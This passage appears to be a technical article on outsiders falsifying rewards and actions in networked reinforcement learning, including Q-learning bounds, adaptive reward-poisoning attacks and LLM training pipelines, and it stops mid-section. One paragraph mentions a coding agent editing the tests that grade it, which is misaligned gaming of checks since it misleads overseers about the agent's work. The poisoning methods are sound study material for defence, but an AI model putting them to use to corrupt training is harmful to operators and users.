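# Reward and action tampering in distributed reinforcement learning

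## How a reinforcement learning loop crosses a network

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to steer robots, recommend products and train language models. Textbook versions run on one computer, but in large systems the parts run on different machines and exchange messages over a network. An outsider who can change those messages can change what the program learns. In reward tampering, the outsider changes the score before the program uses it. In action tampering, the outsider replaces the program's chosen action before it takes effect.

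### The loop and its update rule

The learner is the program that updates its behaviour, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a simulator, a physical machine or a server that hands out tasks. At each step, the learner receives an observation, chooses an action and sends it to the environment. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The observation, action, reward and next observation make up one transition, and a sequence of transitions collected for training is a rollout. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions.

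The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that an observation shows the whole state. The learner usually doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to estimate them or learn without them, using the transitions it receives. As a result, it often has no independent information to check a message against.

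Its aim is a high total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps further off counts as 7.29. A learner with γ = 0 would look only at the next reward.

Many methods keep a Q-function, written Q(s, a): an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A learner with correct Q-values needs no further planning, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest value. Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this family, starts from arbitrary values and corrects one of them after each transition:

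new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s′ is the next state, "max" takes the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1 that sets how far one transition moves the estimate. The expression in the outer parentheses is the Bellman error, the difference between the old estimate and the value calculated from the new transition. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021), a review of the method's uses and weaknesses in network defence, gives the same rule for costs that the learner tries to minimise, so "min" replaces "max".

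In a survey of security in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that should go straight and a rival who changes a reward from +1 to −1. To see what one false reward does, suppose that the car's learner currently values "straight" at 2.0 and "turn right" at 1.5, so the car goes straight. Suppose also that the best value in the next state is 2.0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

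- With the true reward, the Bellman error is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.8. The value of "straight" rises to 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4.
- With the changed reward, the Bellman error is −1 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 2.0 = −1.2. The value of "straight" falls to 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4, below the 1.5 of "turn right".

So one altered number has reversed the learner's preference. The error also spreads to the state just before this one. When the car next updates that state, the rule uses 1.5 as the best value here instead of 2.4, so the estimate is wrong even though the reward is genuine.

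On the other hand, a single unaltered reward for "straight" would repair the error by raising the action's value from 1.4 to 2.1, which restores the old preference. But the learner has to try "straight" again to get that reward, and it now does so only when it explores, meaning that it picks an action at random instead of the one that looks best. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has to be present to falsify those trials too, though there may not be many of them, because learners typically explore on a small share of their steps.

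Action tampering corrupts the same update by changing the action instead of the reward. If the learner sends "straight" and the attacker changes it to "turn right", the car turns right. The reward and next observation come back unaltered, but they are the results of turning right. The learner records them under "straight", so its estimate for that action is wrong.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, rather than through Q-values, so that actions with high rewards become more probable. Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text, without any rewards, and the reinforcement learning that follows mostly uses policy-gradient methods. These methods calculate updates differently from those that keep Q-values, but they also depend on the reward message.

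### From one program to several machines

As a reinforcement learning loop grows, engineers split it across machines. The learner updates the policy on one group of machines, while workers run a recent copy of the policy and collect experience. An environment server hosts the tasks or simulators, and a dedicated reward server may score the results. Each machine is an endpoint of a network link, and the data sent over these links depends a good deal on the application.

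A learner might control a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical, from another building. It sends target temperatures and stirring rates as actions and receives thermocouple readings as observations. The reward is the rate at which the chemical forms. Huang and colleagues count three exposed signals in a system of this kind: the rewards, the observations and the commands. If a command doesn't reach the actuator, the device that carries it out, on time and unaltered, the learner records an action that never happened. Some plants would compute the reward on site and send it. Others would leave the learner to compute it from the sensor readings, so an attacker would have no reward message to alter but could still falsify the reward by falsifying a temperature. People without the sophistication of a state may also have a motive to interfere. Rangi, Xu and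 colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, mention drones that patrol a conservation area, where poachers would gain from falsifying both the feedback and the executed actions.

In a parallel learner with many simulators, each worker typically runs its own simulator, so actions and observations pass between two programs on one machine without crossing the network. Workers send batches of recorded transitions over the network to the learner, which sends back new policy weights (the numbers that define the policy). An attacker on this link cannot change the action in a recorded transition before the simulator executes it. He can still change the action in the record, which has a similar effect on the update, or change the recorded reward. Because each message carries many transitions, he can tamper with many steps by altering one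 message.

Training language models brings back live network traffic. A worker generates an answer to a prompt, perhaps calling tools or running code, and the system then grades the outcome. Designers can choose whether the grade crosses a network. *Relax* (2026) describes a training engine for models that handle text, images and sound, and the engine supports both options. Simple rules, such as a check of the final answer, run inside the rollout loop, while a language model acting as judge runs as an independent service and returns its score in a message. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a reward system for agents that operate a computer's screen. The training side sends each screenshot and action to a separate reward server as soon as it is available, in any order, and the server sorts them. The grade therefore depends on many outgoing messages as well as the one that returns it.

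The environments often run on separate machines too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes environments behind a common HTTP interface that carries prompts, tool calls and session bookkeeping. In *ROSE* (2026), which borrows idle capacity from machines that serve models to users, the environments run on a separate cluster without graphics processors and exchange calls with the workers. The trainer publishes new weights, and the workers fetch them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model, lists this weight distribution as one of two main bottlenecks at scale.

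Other groups run rollout collection as a separate service. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model for programming tasks, describes rollout servers that users reach through standard HTTP interfaces. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), a trainer submits jobs over HTTP, and the service starts a container, runs the agent and evaluates the outcome. Evaluation takes anywhere from a few milliseconds to several minutes, so late scores are normal and lateness alone would be a poor sign of tampering. The HTTP connection can be encrypted, and the whole system may sit inside a private network, so we can learn from these designs where messages pass but not whether an outsider could access them.

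| Link | Remote robot or plant | Parallel simulators | Language model with remote graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to environment | motor or valve commands | usually inside one machine | tool calls, code to run |
| Environment to policy | sensor readings, sometimes the reward | usually inside one machine | prompts, tool results, screenshots |
| To the reward server | usually none | usually none | the answer, or each step of it |
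| From the reward server | usually none | usually none | a score |
| Worker to learner | logged transitions, if the two are separate | batches of transitions | rollouts with their rewards |
| Learner to worker | policy weights, if the two are separate | policy weights | policy weights |

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with an additional machine, a gateway server that relays all traffic between the machines that run the model and those that host the environments. The gateway is a legitimate part of the system and makes it easy to attach new kinds of environment, but an attacker would choose the same position because all the traffic passes through it.

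### What an attacker on the link can do

Network engineers have a standard threat model for this adversary. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets it out for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The model assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel. In a reinforcement learning loop, that control gives the attacker six abilities.

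- Read a message. The attacker learns the observations, the rewards or the weights, and with them a good deal about the task and the current policy. Nothing changes yet, but a well-aimed attack often starts here.
- Alter it. The reward, the observation or the action arrives with a different value.
- Drop it. The learner misses a reward, or the plant never receives a command.
- Delay it. A genuine reward turns up late, and a careless learner may credit it to the wrong action.
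- Replay it. The attacker records a genuine message and sends it again, so that one lucky transition counts many times. He does not need to understand the message for this.
- Inject a new one. The learner receives a transition that no worker ever collected.

Some attackers have only some of the capabilities on this list, while a man-in-the-middle attacker has them all. A passive attacker can read messages but not write them. A blind attacker, in Rescorla and Korver's terms, can send forged messages but cannot see the replies. In the strict sense of RFC 3552, a man-in-the-middle attacker poses as the sender to the receiver and as the receiver to the sender, so that both believe they have a direct connection. Writers on reinforcement learning use the term more loosely, for anyone between learner and environment who can see and change what passes. On a local network, an attacker can get into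 this position by announcing that a victim's network address belongs to his own machine. Rescorla and Korver called this trivial in 2003, with tools readily available. They also warn that a firewall at the edge of a network gives no protection against someone already inside, which matters for training clusters whose operators rely on a private network.

Research has covered the six abilities unevenly. When Huang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, most papers dealt with falsified values, few with jamming or lost messages, and very few with attacks on the actuators.

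Communication security offers three distinct protections. Encryption keeps the content secret from a listener. Integrity protection lets the receiver detect that a message has changed in transit, typically with a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes with a secret key. Authentication establishes who is at the other end. Encryption alone does not stop a replay, since an attacker can resend a message without being able to read it, and integrity protection helps little if the message came from the attacker. Rescorla and Korver add that authenticating one side of a connection is enough to keep out a man in the middle. That is enough for web shopping, but in distributed training it can leave the learner unable to verify who is sending it rollouts, even when the workers have verified that they reached the real learner.

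These measures protect only the link, so the machines at each end must still be trusted. RFC 3552 assumes in general that the endpoints have not been compromised, and describes protection when one has been as extraordinarily difficult, though good design can limit the damage. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, a later IETF draft that has since expired, points out that protection against compromised or malicious endpoints is often necessary too. A dishonest worker can invent a reward, attach a valid tag and send it over an encrypted connection. The learner's checks all pass, because they only confirm that the message is the one the worker sent. Similarly, if the encrypted connections in the KAT-Coder design end at the gateway, anyone who takes over the gateway gains all six abilities without breaking the encryption.

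Other literature uses "reward tampering" for a different problem, in which the agent under training alters its own reward. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests that grade it. Network authentication does not prevent this, because no outsider is involved and every message may arrive intact. The remedy is to limit what the agent can reach from inside its environment.

A learner cannot simply notice an attacker who rewrites its rewards. In reinforcement learning theory, the environment includes everything the learner cannot change at will, and so it includes the attacker. If the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state and action, the environment and the attacker together form an ordinary Markov decision process with different rewards or transitions. Q-learning will correctly solve this altered process instead of the original one.

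### During training and after it

How long the harm lasts depends on when the tampering happens. Tampering during training changes the policy that the learner acquires, and the change remains after the attack ends. After training, the policy no longer updates. A false observation can still lead it to a harmful action, and a swapped command can still do damage in the plant, but correct behaviour returns once the messages are correct again. A false reward has no effect at this stage unless another part of the system uses it. Huang and colleagues also distinguish a test phase between training and use, in which false signals mislead the operators about how well the policy performs. The operators could then approve a bad policy even if nobody had attacked the training.

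Systems that go on learning in use do not have this clean division, and for them every message is a training message.

### Target policy and attack cost

An attacker may only want the learner to fail. Most of the theory concerns a more ambitious one, with a particular behaviour in mind: the target policy. Rangi and colleagues give a definition for tasks that come in episodes, T of them, with H steps each. At a given step the learner is in state s and chooses action a. The attacker may replace a by another action a°, and the environment executes a° and produces its reward r(s, a°). The attacker may then add a number ε to that reward, so that the learner receives

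r° = r(s, a°) + ε

In pure reward tampering, a° always equals a; in pure action tampering, ε is always zero. The attack succeeds if the target policy is strictly optimal under the rewards the learner receives, meaning that any policy that chooses a different action in some state at some step has a strictly lower expected total reward from there to the end of the episode. A competent learner then comes to follow the target policy on its own, because that policy appears to earn the most reward.

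Attack cost measures how much interference this takes. For rewards, Rangi and colleagues add up the absolute size of ε over all steps; for actions, they count the steps at which a° differs from a. In the example of the car, changing +1 to −1 costs 2, and replacing "straight" by "turn right" costs 1. They then add the two figures together by convention. With rewards between 0 and 1, this makes one swapped action count as much as moving a reward across its entire range. Someone who already controls an unprotected link would need about the same effort for either, so the cost probably makes most sense as a rough measure of how much there is for a defender to notice. Its growth matters because if the total rises more slowly than the number of episodes, the average interference per episode shrinks towards zero, and the attack becomes harder to see the longer the training runs.

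How much an attacker must change also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the Markov decision process in advance and can calculate the smallest set of changes needed. A black-box attacker has to learn the task from the traffic, as the learner does. Attackers may also face limits that a sum over steps doesn't capture. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who can falsify the signal only in certain states, or only by less than a fixed amount, and they measure the interference by the distance between the true cost function and the false one.

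## Falsified rewards and the policy Q-learning converges to

In the simplest form of reward tampering, the attacker chooses a reward for every state-action pair in advance and substitutes it each time that pair occurs. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out what Q-learning does under such an attack. Their learner minimises costs, so the formulas here reverse the signs to fit rewards, except in the later reservoir example, which keeps the costs.

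Attackers in this model differ in what they know. An omniscient attacker is a white-box attacker who also sees the history so far. A peer attacker sees the same states, actions and rewards as the learner, roughly like someone reading an unencrypted link. An ignorant attacker sees only past rewards, so his rule can depend only on the reward, such as reversing its sign. A blind attacker sees nothing.

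Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the same state and action always produce the same false reward. The term is slightly too strong, because an operator who knows roughly what the reward should be could still notice a false one. Such an attack removes only one clue, since the learner never receives conflicting rewards for the same state and action.

### Why the learning still converges

One might expect false rewards to make training unstable. A consistent table of them doesn't, and the reason lies in the update rule. Write F for the operation that takes a table of Q-values and calculates a new one:

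F(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of max Q(s′, a′) over the possible next states s′)

The correct Q-values are the ones that F leaves unchanged. Suppose two tables of Q-values differ by at most D in every entry, and we apply F to both. The reward r(s, a) appears in both results, so it cancels when we subtract them. The highest values in each next state differ by at most D, and the factor γ shrinks this to γD. Each application of F therefore brings the tables closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, F leaves exactly one table unchanged.

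If the attacker replaces r with a false reward r̃, the false reward cancels in the same way. So the falsified problem also has exactly one solution, and Q-learning finds it with probability 1 under its usual conditions. The learner has to keep trying every action in every state, and the false rewards have to be bounded. The step sizes have to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the estimates can travel any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random errors die out. An operator watching for erratic training will see nothing unusual, because the Q-values still converge.

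### How far the Q-values can move

Let Δ be the largest change the attacker makes to any reward in the table, and let D now be the largest resulting difference between a false Q-value Q̃ and the true one. Subtracting the two fixed-point equations gives, for any state and action,

Q̃(s, a) − Q(s, a) = (r̃(s, a) − r(s, a)) + γ × (average of max Q̃(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, a′))

The change in reward is at most Δ in size. The difference between the two maxima is at most D, since no entry differs by more than that. Hence D ≤ Δ + γD, and rearranging gives

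D ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

A change in rewards can change the Q-values by ten times as much when γ = 0.9, and by a hundred times as much when γ = 0.99. This happens because the learner expects the same false reward at every later step, and the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

In a simple example, there is one state, and the learner stays in it whatever it does. Action A gives a reward of 1.0 and action B gives 0.8, with γ = 0.9. Always choosing A gives a discounted return of 1.0/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8.

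If the attacker lowers the reward for A to 0.79, B becomes the better choice, and always choosing it is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Then Q(B) = 8.0 and Q(A) = 0.79 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.99, so the learner switches its preference from A to B. The value of A has fallen by 2.01, which is close to the bound of 0.21/(1 − 0.9) = 2.1.

To shift the Q-values by the full 2.1, the attacker would lower both rewards by 0.21. The Q-values would then be 7.9 and 7.7, so A would still be the preferred action even though the values had moved as far as possible. To change the policy, the attacker has to change the values relative to one another, and a large overall shift does not show that the attack has succeeded.

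### The robust region

The same bound also gives a guarantee for the defender. In the example, the nearest tie between A and B is at Q(A) = Q(B) = 9.9, so at least one of the values must change by 0.1 or more. By the bound, this requires changing a reward by at least 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01. If every false reward differs from the true one by less than 0.01, the learner will still learn to prefer A.

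Huang and Zhu define a robust region around the true reward table, within which no falsified table can produce the attacker's target policy. The region's radius is 1 − γ times the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest Q-table under which the target policy would be best. This radius is positive if the true best action is unique in every state.

The guarantee is cautious, however. In the example, the attacker has to close a difference of 0.2 between the rewards. If he can change both, he has to shift each by a little more than 0.1, which is ten times the guaranteed radius. If he can change only the reward for A, he has to shift it by more than 0.2.

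There is an exact test as well, for someone who knows the environment. Assume that the learner already follows the target policy, and calculate the value V†(s) of each state under the false rewards. Q-learning will converge to the target policy if and only if every other action a in every state satisfies

r̃(s, a) + γ × (average of V†(s′)) < V†(s)

In the example, V† is 8 when the target action is B, so the reward for A must be less than 8 − 7.2 = 0.8, and 0.79 is low enough. Because these conditions are linear in the false rewards, an omniscient attacker can find the smallest sufficient change with ordinary optimisation software if he measures size by the sum of squared changes or by the largest single change. If he instead wants to alter as few entries as possible, he faces a combinatorial search, which is much harder for a large table.

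### A reservoir with false costs

Huang and Zhu applied the theory to a small model of a hydroelectric reservoir. The learner opens or shuts a valve that feeds the turbine, and the water level is full, medium or low. Costs are negative when the plant earns money from electricity. A full reservoir with a shut valve may overflow, so its cost is high. The discount factor is 0.8.

| Level | Cost, valve shut | Cost, valve open | Q-value, shut | Q-value, open |
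|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | −5 | 8.71 | −26.61 |
| Medium | 6 | −10 | −15.48 | −27.19 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | −19.12 | −15.30 |

Lower values are better here, so the correct policy opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level to save water. To get the valve shut when the reservoir is full, the attacker has to overcome a difference of 8.71 + 26.61 = 35.32 between the values of the two actions. If the two values meet halfway, each moves by 17.66. Multiplying this by 1 − 0.8 gives a robust region of radius 3.532, so an attacker who can change each cost by at most 3.5 is certain to fail.

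The exact conditions for this table require a much larger change in the costs, about 17.7. The attacker would report a cost of roughly 12.3 instead of 30 for the shut valve at the full level, and raise every other cost by 17.7.

Limiting an attacker's access to the sensors does not necessarily protect the plant. Suppose the attacker can falsify only the costs reported at the full level and wants the valve shut at that level and open at the other two. Huang and Zhu derive a condition under which such partial access is enough whatever the true costs at the other levels, and this example meets it. With the costs in the table, the attacker could succeed by reporting 9 instead of 30 for the shut valve and 40 instead of −5 for the open one.

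The learner then keeps the valve open at the low level, where it should be shut, even though every cost it receives at that level is true. It avoids saving water because that may lead to a full reservoir, which now appears to have a high cost at either valve setting. The model is an illustration with three states and invented probabilities, but the mechanism is general because Q-learning propagates a false reward back to the states that lead to it. Authenticating the readings from only some states would therefore leave decisions in those states open to manipulation.

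### Attacks that follow the learner's Q-values

A fixed table of false rewards doesn't change as the learner trains. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who sees the learner's current Q-values and adjusts each false reward to them. This is a strong assumption, though perhaps less so on a network. Q-learning's updates are deterministic given the transition, so an attacker who reads every transition and knows the learner's starting values and step sizes can reproduce its Q-values exactly.

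The attacker may change each reward by at most Δ, and he wants to minimise the number of steps at which the learner's Q-values fail to favour the target policy. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a control problem. Its state consists of the latest transition and the learner's whole Q-table, and its action is a number between −Δ and Δ that the attacker adds to the reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the problem is a Markov decision process, and the attacker can train a second reinforcement learning program to attack the learner.

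#### When an attack must fail and when it can succeed

If the false reward for the same action changes from one step to the next, the learner has no single Q-table to converge to, and the fixed-point argument no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the attacked learner with two hypothetical copies that go through exactly the same states and actions. One copy receives every true reward plus Δ, and the other receives every true reward minus Δ. Their rewards are consistent, so they converge to the true Q-values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ), respectively. All three learners start with the same Q-values, and a higher reward never lowers a Q-value, so the attacked learner's Q-values always stay between those of the two copies.

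In the long run, then, the adaptive attacker faces the same limit of Δ/(1 − γ) as an attacker with a fixed table. Two safety thresholds follow from this limit.

- Take the difference in Q-value between the best and second-best action in each state. If Δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest of these differences, the learner eventually finds the correct policy despite the attack.
- Take the largest difference that the target policy would have to overturn. If Δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times that, the attacker cannot make the target policy last, though he may still prevent the learner from settling on the correct one.

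For the reservoir, the limit on enforcing the target policy is the radius of the robust region, 0.1 × 35.32 = 3.532. The guarantee therefore holds however the attacker varies the false rewards.

Conversely, a fixed table is certain to work once Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest Q-value difference it must overturn. The attacker raises the Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers the others by the same amount, and works out which rewards would produce those values. For a target policy that names one action in each state, this upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so for a wide range of Δ the thresholds don't determine whether an attack can succeed. In the example with actions A and B, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.19, and a fixed table needs a little over 0.1.

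Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers choose rewards with large differences between good and bad actions. If a plausibility check is the only limit on the attacker, these differences have to be large compared with the range of plausible rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would therefore help little, since that range would also grow tenfold.

#### The five-state chain

The running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right end. The learner can step left or right, each step costs 0.1, and reaching the goal earns 1. The correct policy is to always move right. The attacker wants the learner to follow this policy except in the left-most state, where it should move left into the wall.

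For this task the two safety thresholds coincide at 0.0069, and a fixed table is certain to work above 0.132. The researchers ran each attack 1,000 times on a learner that explored on 10% of its steps, and counted the steps out of 100,000 at which the learner did not yet hold the target policy. The count averaged 9,430 for a fixed table with changes of up to 0.2, and 30.4 for an attack that followed the Q-values with changes of up to 1. The ratio between these counts overstates the benefit of adapting, because the second attack could also make larger changes. At equal limits, the benefit depended heavily on the size of the limit. At a limit of 1, the best adaptive attack took about 13 steps and fixed tables remained slow. At 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones, though attacks still succeeded below the 0.132 threshold.

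#### Why adapting saves time

An attacker with a fixed table has to wait until the learner visits the states he cares about. In the chain, the learner starts near the goal and moves right except when it explores and randomly picks left, which happens 5% of the time. The expected wait until it reaches the left-most state grows about 19-fold with every state added to the chain, because the learner is 19 times as likely to step right as left. In general, the number of steps an attack with a fixed table needs can grow exponentially with the number of states.

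The *Fast Adaptive Attack* of Zhang and colleagues leads the learner to one target state at a time. For each one, it first teaches the learner a temporary policy that reaches that state, then teaches the target action there. It begins with the target states furthest from the start. If it first taught "move right" in the second state from the left, it could no longer bring the learner to the left-most state without undoing that lesson.

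The attacker needs only a few visits to change each preference, because he can calculate the reward that makes an action just better or just worse than the alternatives. In the example with Q(A) at 10, Q(B) at 9.8 and a step size of 0.5, the true reward of 1.0 would leave Q(A) at 10. To push Q(A) down to 9.79, the attacker must lower the reward by 0.21/0.5 = 0.42, so he reports 0.58, and B becomes the preferred action after a single update.

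At the next step, the true reward for B would lower its value to 9.71, below A again, so the attacker has to report 0.98 instead of 0.8 to hold it at 9.8. Alternatively, the attacker could lower Q(A) to 7.99 by reporting a reward of −3.02 once. True rewards for B would then keep it above A until the learner explored A again. A fast attack therefore requires large changes to the rewards. A learner that rejects rewards outside a known range blocks such changes, and tampering with rewards alone may then fail altogether.

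The time the *Fast Adaptive Attack* takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, as long as the attacker has few target states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies part of the upper bound on this time by 20. In experiments on chains of 3 to 12 states, with reward changes of up to 2, attack time grew linearly with the length of the chain for the adaptive attacks and exponentially for the fixed tables.

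Training an attacker from scratch worked less well. On chains and on a 10 × 10 grid, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm never found an attack that achieved all the target actions, probably because it rarely came across the distant target states. The algorithm did better when Zhang and colleagues started it from their hand-built attack, and on one grid task it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

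### An attacker who starts with no knowledge

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the environment. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) assume that he knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. Their attacker sees only states, actions and rewards. He faces a series of learners that train on the same task one after another, as personal assistants or driving programs might.

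The attack builds on a method for an informed attacker that leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. It lowers the reward for each other action by the amount that action would gain over the target policy, plus a safety margin. In the example with target action B, choosing A once and B ever after is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, compared with 8 for always choosing B. The attacker therefore lowers the reward for A by 0.2 plus a margin of 0.01, which gives the reward of 0.79 used above. Once the learner has switched to B, the attacker changes a reward only when the learner tries A again.

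Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the learner makes such trials less and less often, as many provably efficient algorithms do. The average interference per step then shrinks towards zero. If the learner explored at a constant rate, the average would level off above zero.

The attacker first learns the environment from data that the early learners collect. He replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, so every action has the same average reward. The learner cannot know that the averages are equal, and if it neglected an action, it would also fail in a slightly different environment where that action had a higher average reward. The paper proves that any learner with a sufficiently strong guarantee must therefore try every action many times, and that the closer to the optimum it can get, the more data it collects for the attacker.

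After each learner finishes, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with the data so far. He stops exploring when the remaining uncertainty adds no more than a chosen amount m to the changes he needs. He then lowers the rewards enough to enforce the target policy in every environment still possible. Averaged over L learners, the effort of exploration falls roughly as log L divided by L, and the remaining effort is close to what a fully informed attacker would need.

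The result is a theorem with demanding conditions, and the paper contains no experiments. The theorem requires finitely many states, learners that reach every state under any policy, and enough successive learners to make the exploration worthwhile. In practice, the exploration would be the most conspicuous part, since the early learners train on pure noise and learn nothing useful. Rakhsha and colleagues mention that an attacker who has already eavesdropped on enough of the normal behaviour of earlier learners can skip the exploration and go straight to the attack. Encrypting the rewards, observations and actions would deprive him of that data.

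### Deep reinforcement learning

A walking robot's joint angles take infinitely many values, so its Q-values can't be stored in a table. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, and the convergence proofs no longer apply. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) tested how much tampering such learners withstand. Their attacker has little memory or computing power and doesn't know the learner's algorithm or the dynamics of the environment. He reads the current state, action and reward, and immediately decides whether to change the reward. He wants only to make the learner perform badly and has no particular target policy.

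Xu and colleagues call the approach an adversarial Markov decision process (MDP) attack, and they compared three rules for generating the false rewards. As with a fixed table, the rule never changes during an attack, so a competent learner will solve the falsified task. The attacker needs a task whose solution is bad in the real environment, and wants to make as few changes as possible.

- Random times: the attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount at randomly chosen steps.
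- Action evasion: he generates a random policy and subtracts a penalty whenever the learner's action is close to what that policy would do. The learner comes to avoid one set of actions in every state, and in some states it will need them.
- Action inducing: he subtracts the penalty whenever the learner's action is *not* close to the random policy, so the learner comes to imitate it.

Under action evasion and action inducing, a learner that has adapted rarely triggers the penalty, so the tampering fades out. Under the random-time rule, tampering does not decline as the learner adapts. The rule is useless if all episodes have the same length, because subtracting the same average amount everywhere then leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as in the example with A and B.

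The experiments covered four simple control tasks with discrete actions and four simulated robots with continuous ones. Training took 80,000 to 120,000 steps for the simple tasks and 600,000 for the robots. The attacker could alter only a limited number of steps, with limits on the change at each step and on the total change per episode. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, he could change each reward by up to 25 and the rewards in an episode by up to 2,500 in total. The table gives the score of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs, for two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC scored 3,496.

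| Hopper: share of steps altered | TD3, random times | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | SAC, random times | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

With action evasion, altering 2% of the rewards kept both algorithms from learning to hop at all. At 0.5%, both still learned most of the task, probably because the attacker reached the limit on altered rewards before the learner had stopped taking the penalised actions, and true rewards then corrected the estimates. The results for SAC at 1% varied so much between runs that the average of about 2,220 may well come from a mixture of failed and near-normal runs. Action inducing appears to weaken between 1% and 2%,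 but with ten runs and a spread of several hundred points, the difference is more likely to be chance than a real effect.

The ranking of the rules also depended on the task. Action evasion did far more damage than action inducing to one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but action inducing worked better on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Neither did much to one of the learners on LunarLander, a landing task. An attacker with some inside knowledge can do more damage. Action evasion usually became stronger when Xu and colleagues replaced the random policy with a good one, so that the learner avoided the actions it needed.

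They also tried the obvious attack of reversing the sign of the rewards. When limited to 1% of the steps on Hopper, it left TD3 at 3,157 and SAC at 3,521, hardly different from no attack. Reversing the reward at every step should, in principle, make the learner converge to the worst possible policy, but reversing it at only 1% of the steps has little effect. Others had used sign reversal to test a learning algorithm meant to tolerate false rewards, and passing such a weak test is little evidence that the algorithm would withstand stronger attacks.

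Xu and colleagues altered the rewards on only a small share of steps, but they altered them by large amounts. On Hopper the change was 25, while the best policies average about 4 per step. Across the eight tasks, the permitted change was three to seven times the corresponding average range. They chose such large values because smaller ones might have had no effect. A learner that knew the plausible range of its rewards could have discarded many of the false ones, at least on tasks where genuine rewards never vary that much.

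## Changing the action and the reward together

A learner that discards every reward outside a known range can stop an attacker who can change only the rewards. Rangi and colleagues proved this for rewards between 0 and 1, and found that an attacker who only swaps actions can also fail. But an attacker who does both can teach the learner any target policy whose actions all have a positive average reward. This attacker needs no prior knowledge of the task and has to intervene less and less often as training goes on.

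At each step, this attacker sees the state and the learner's chosen action, and can change both the action and the reward. If the attacker changes the action, the learner still observes the true next state but attributes it to the action it chose.

### Intervening only on departures

In the attack by Rangi and colleagues, the attacker changes nothing when the learner picks the target action, which limits the total amount of tampering. A successful attack makes the learner follow the target policy at nearly every step, so even a small change at each of those steps would add up to a total that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, T. The learner departs from the target policy less often as it adapts, so an attacker who acts only on those departures can keep the total growing more slowly than T.

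*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) describes and rejects an attack that shows what happens without the rule. When the learner picks the best action, the attacker executes the target action instead, and vice versa. The learner concludes that the target action is best and nearly always chooses it, so the attacker has to swap nearly every action for as long as training lasts. The swap also doesn't reduce the learner's reward, because the environment still executes the best action. The harm would begin only when the attacker stopped swapping and the environment received the learner's real choices.

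### What false rewards cannot do alone

To show that reward tampering can fail, Rangi and colleagues built a task with two states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the learner in its current state, and "switch" moves it to the other.

| State | Reward for "stay" | Reward for "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

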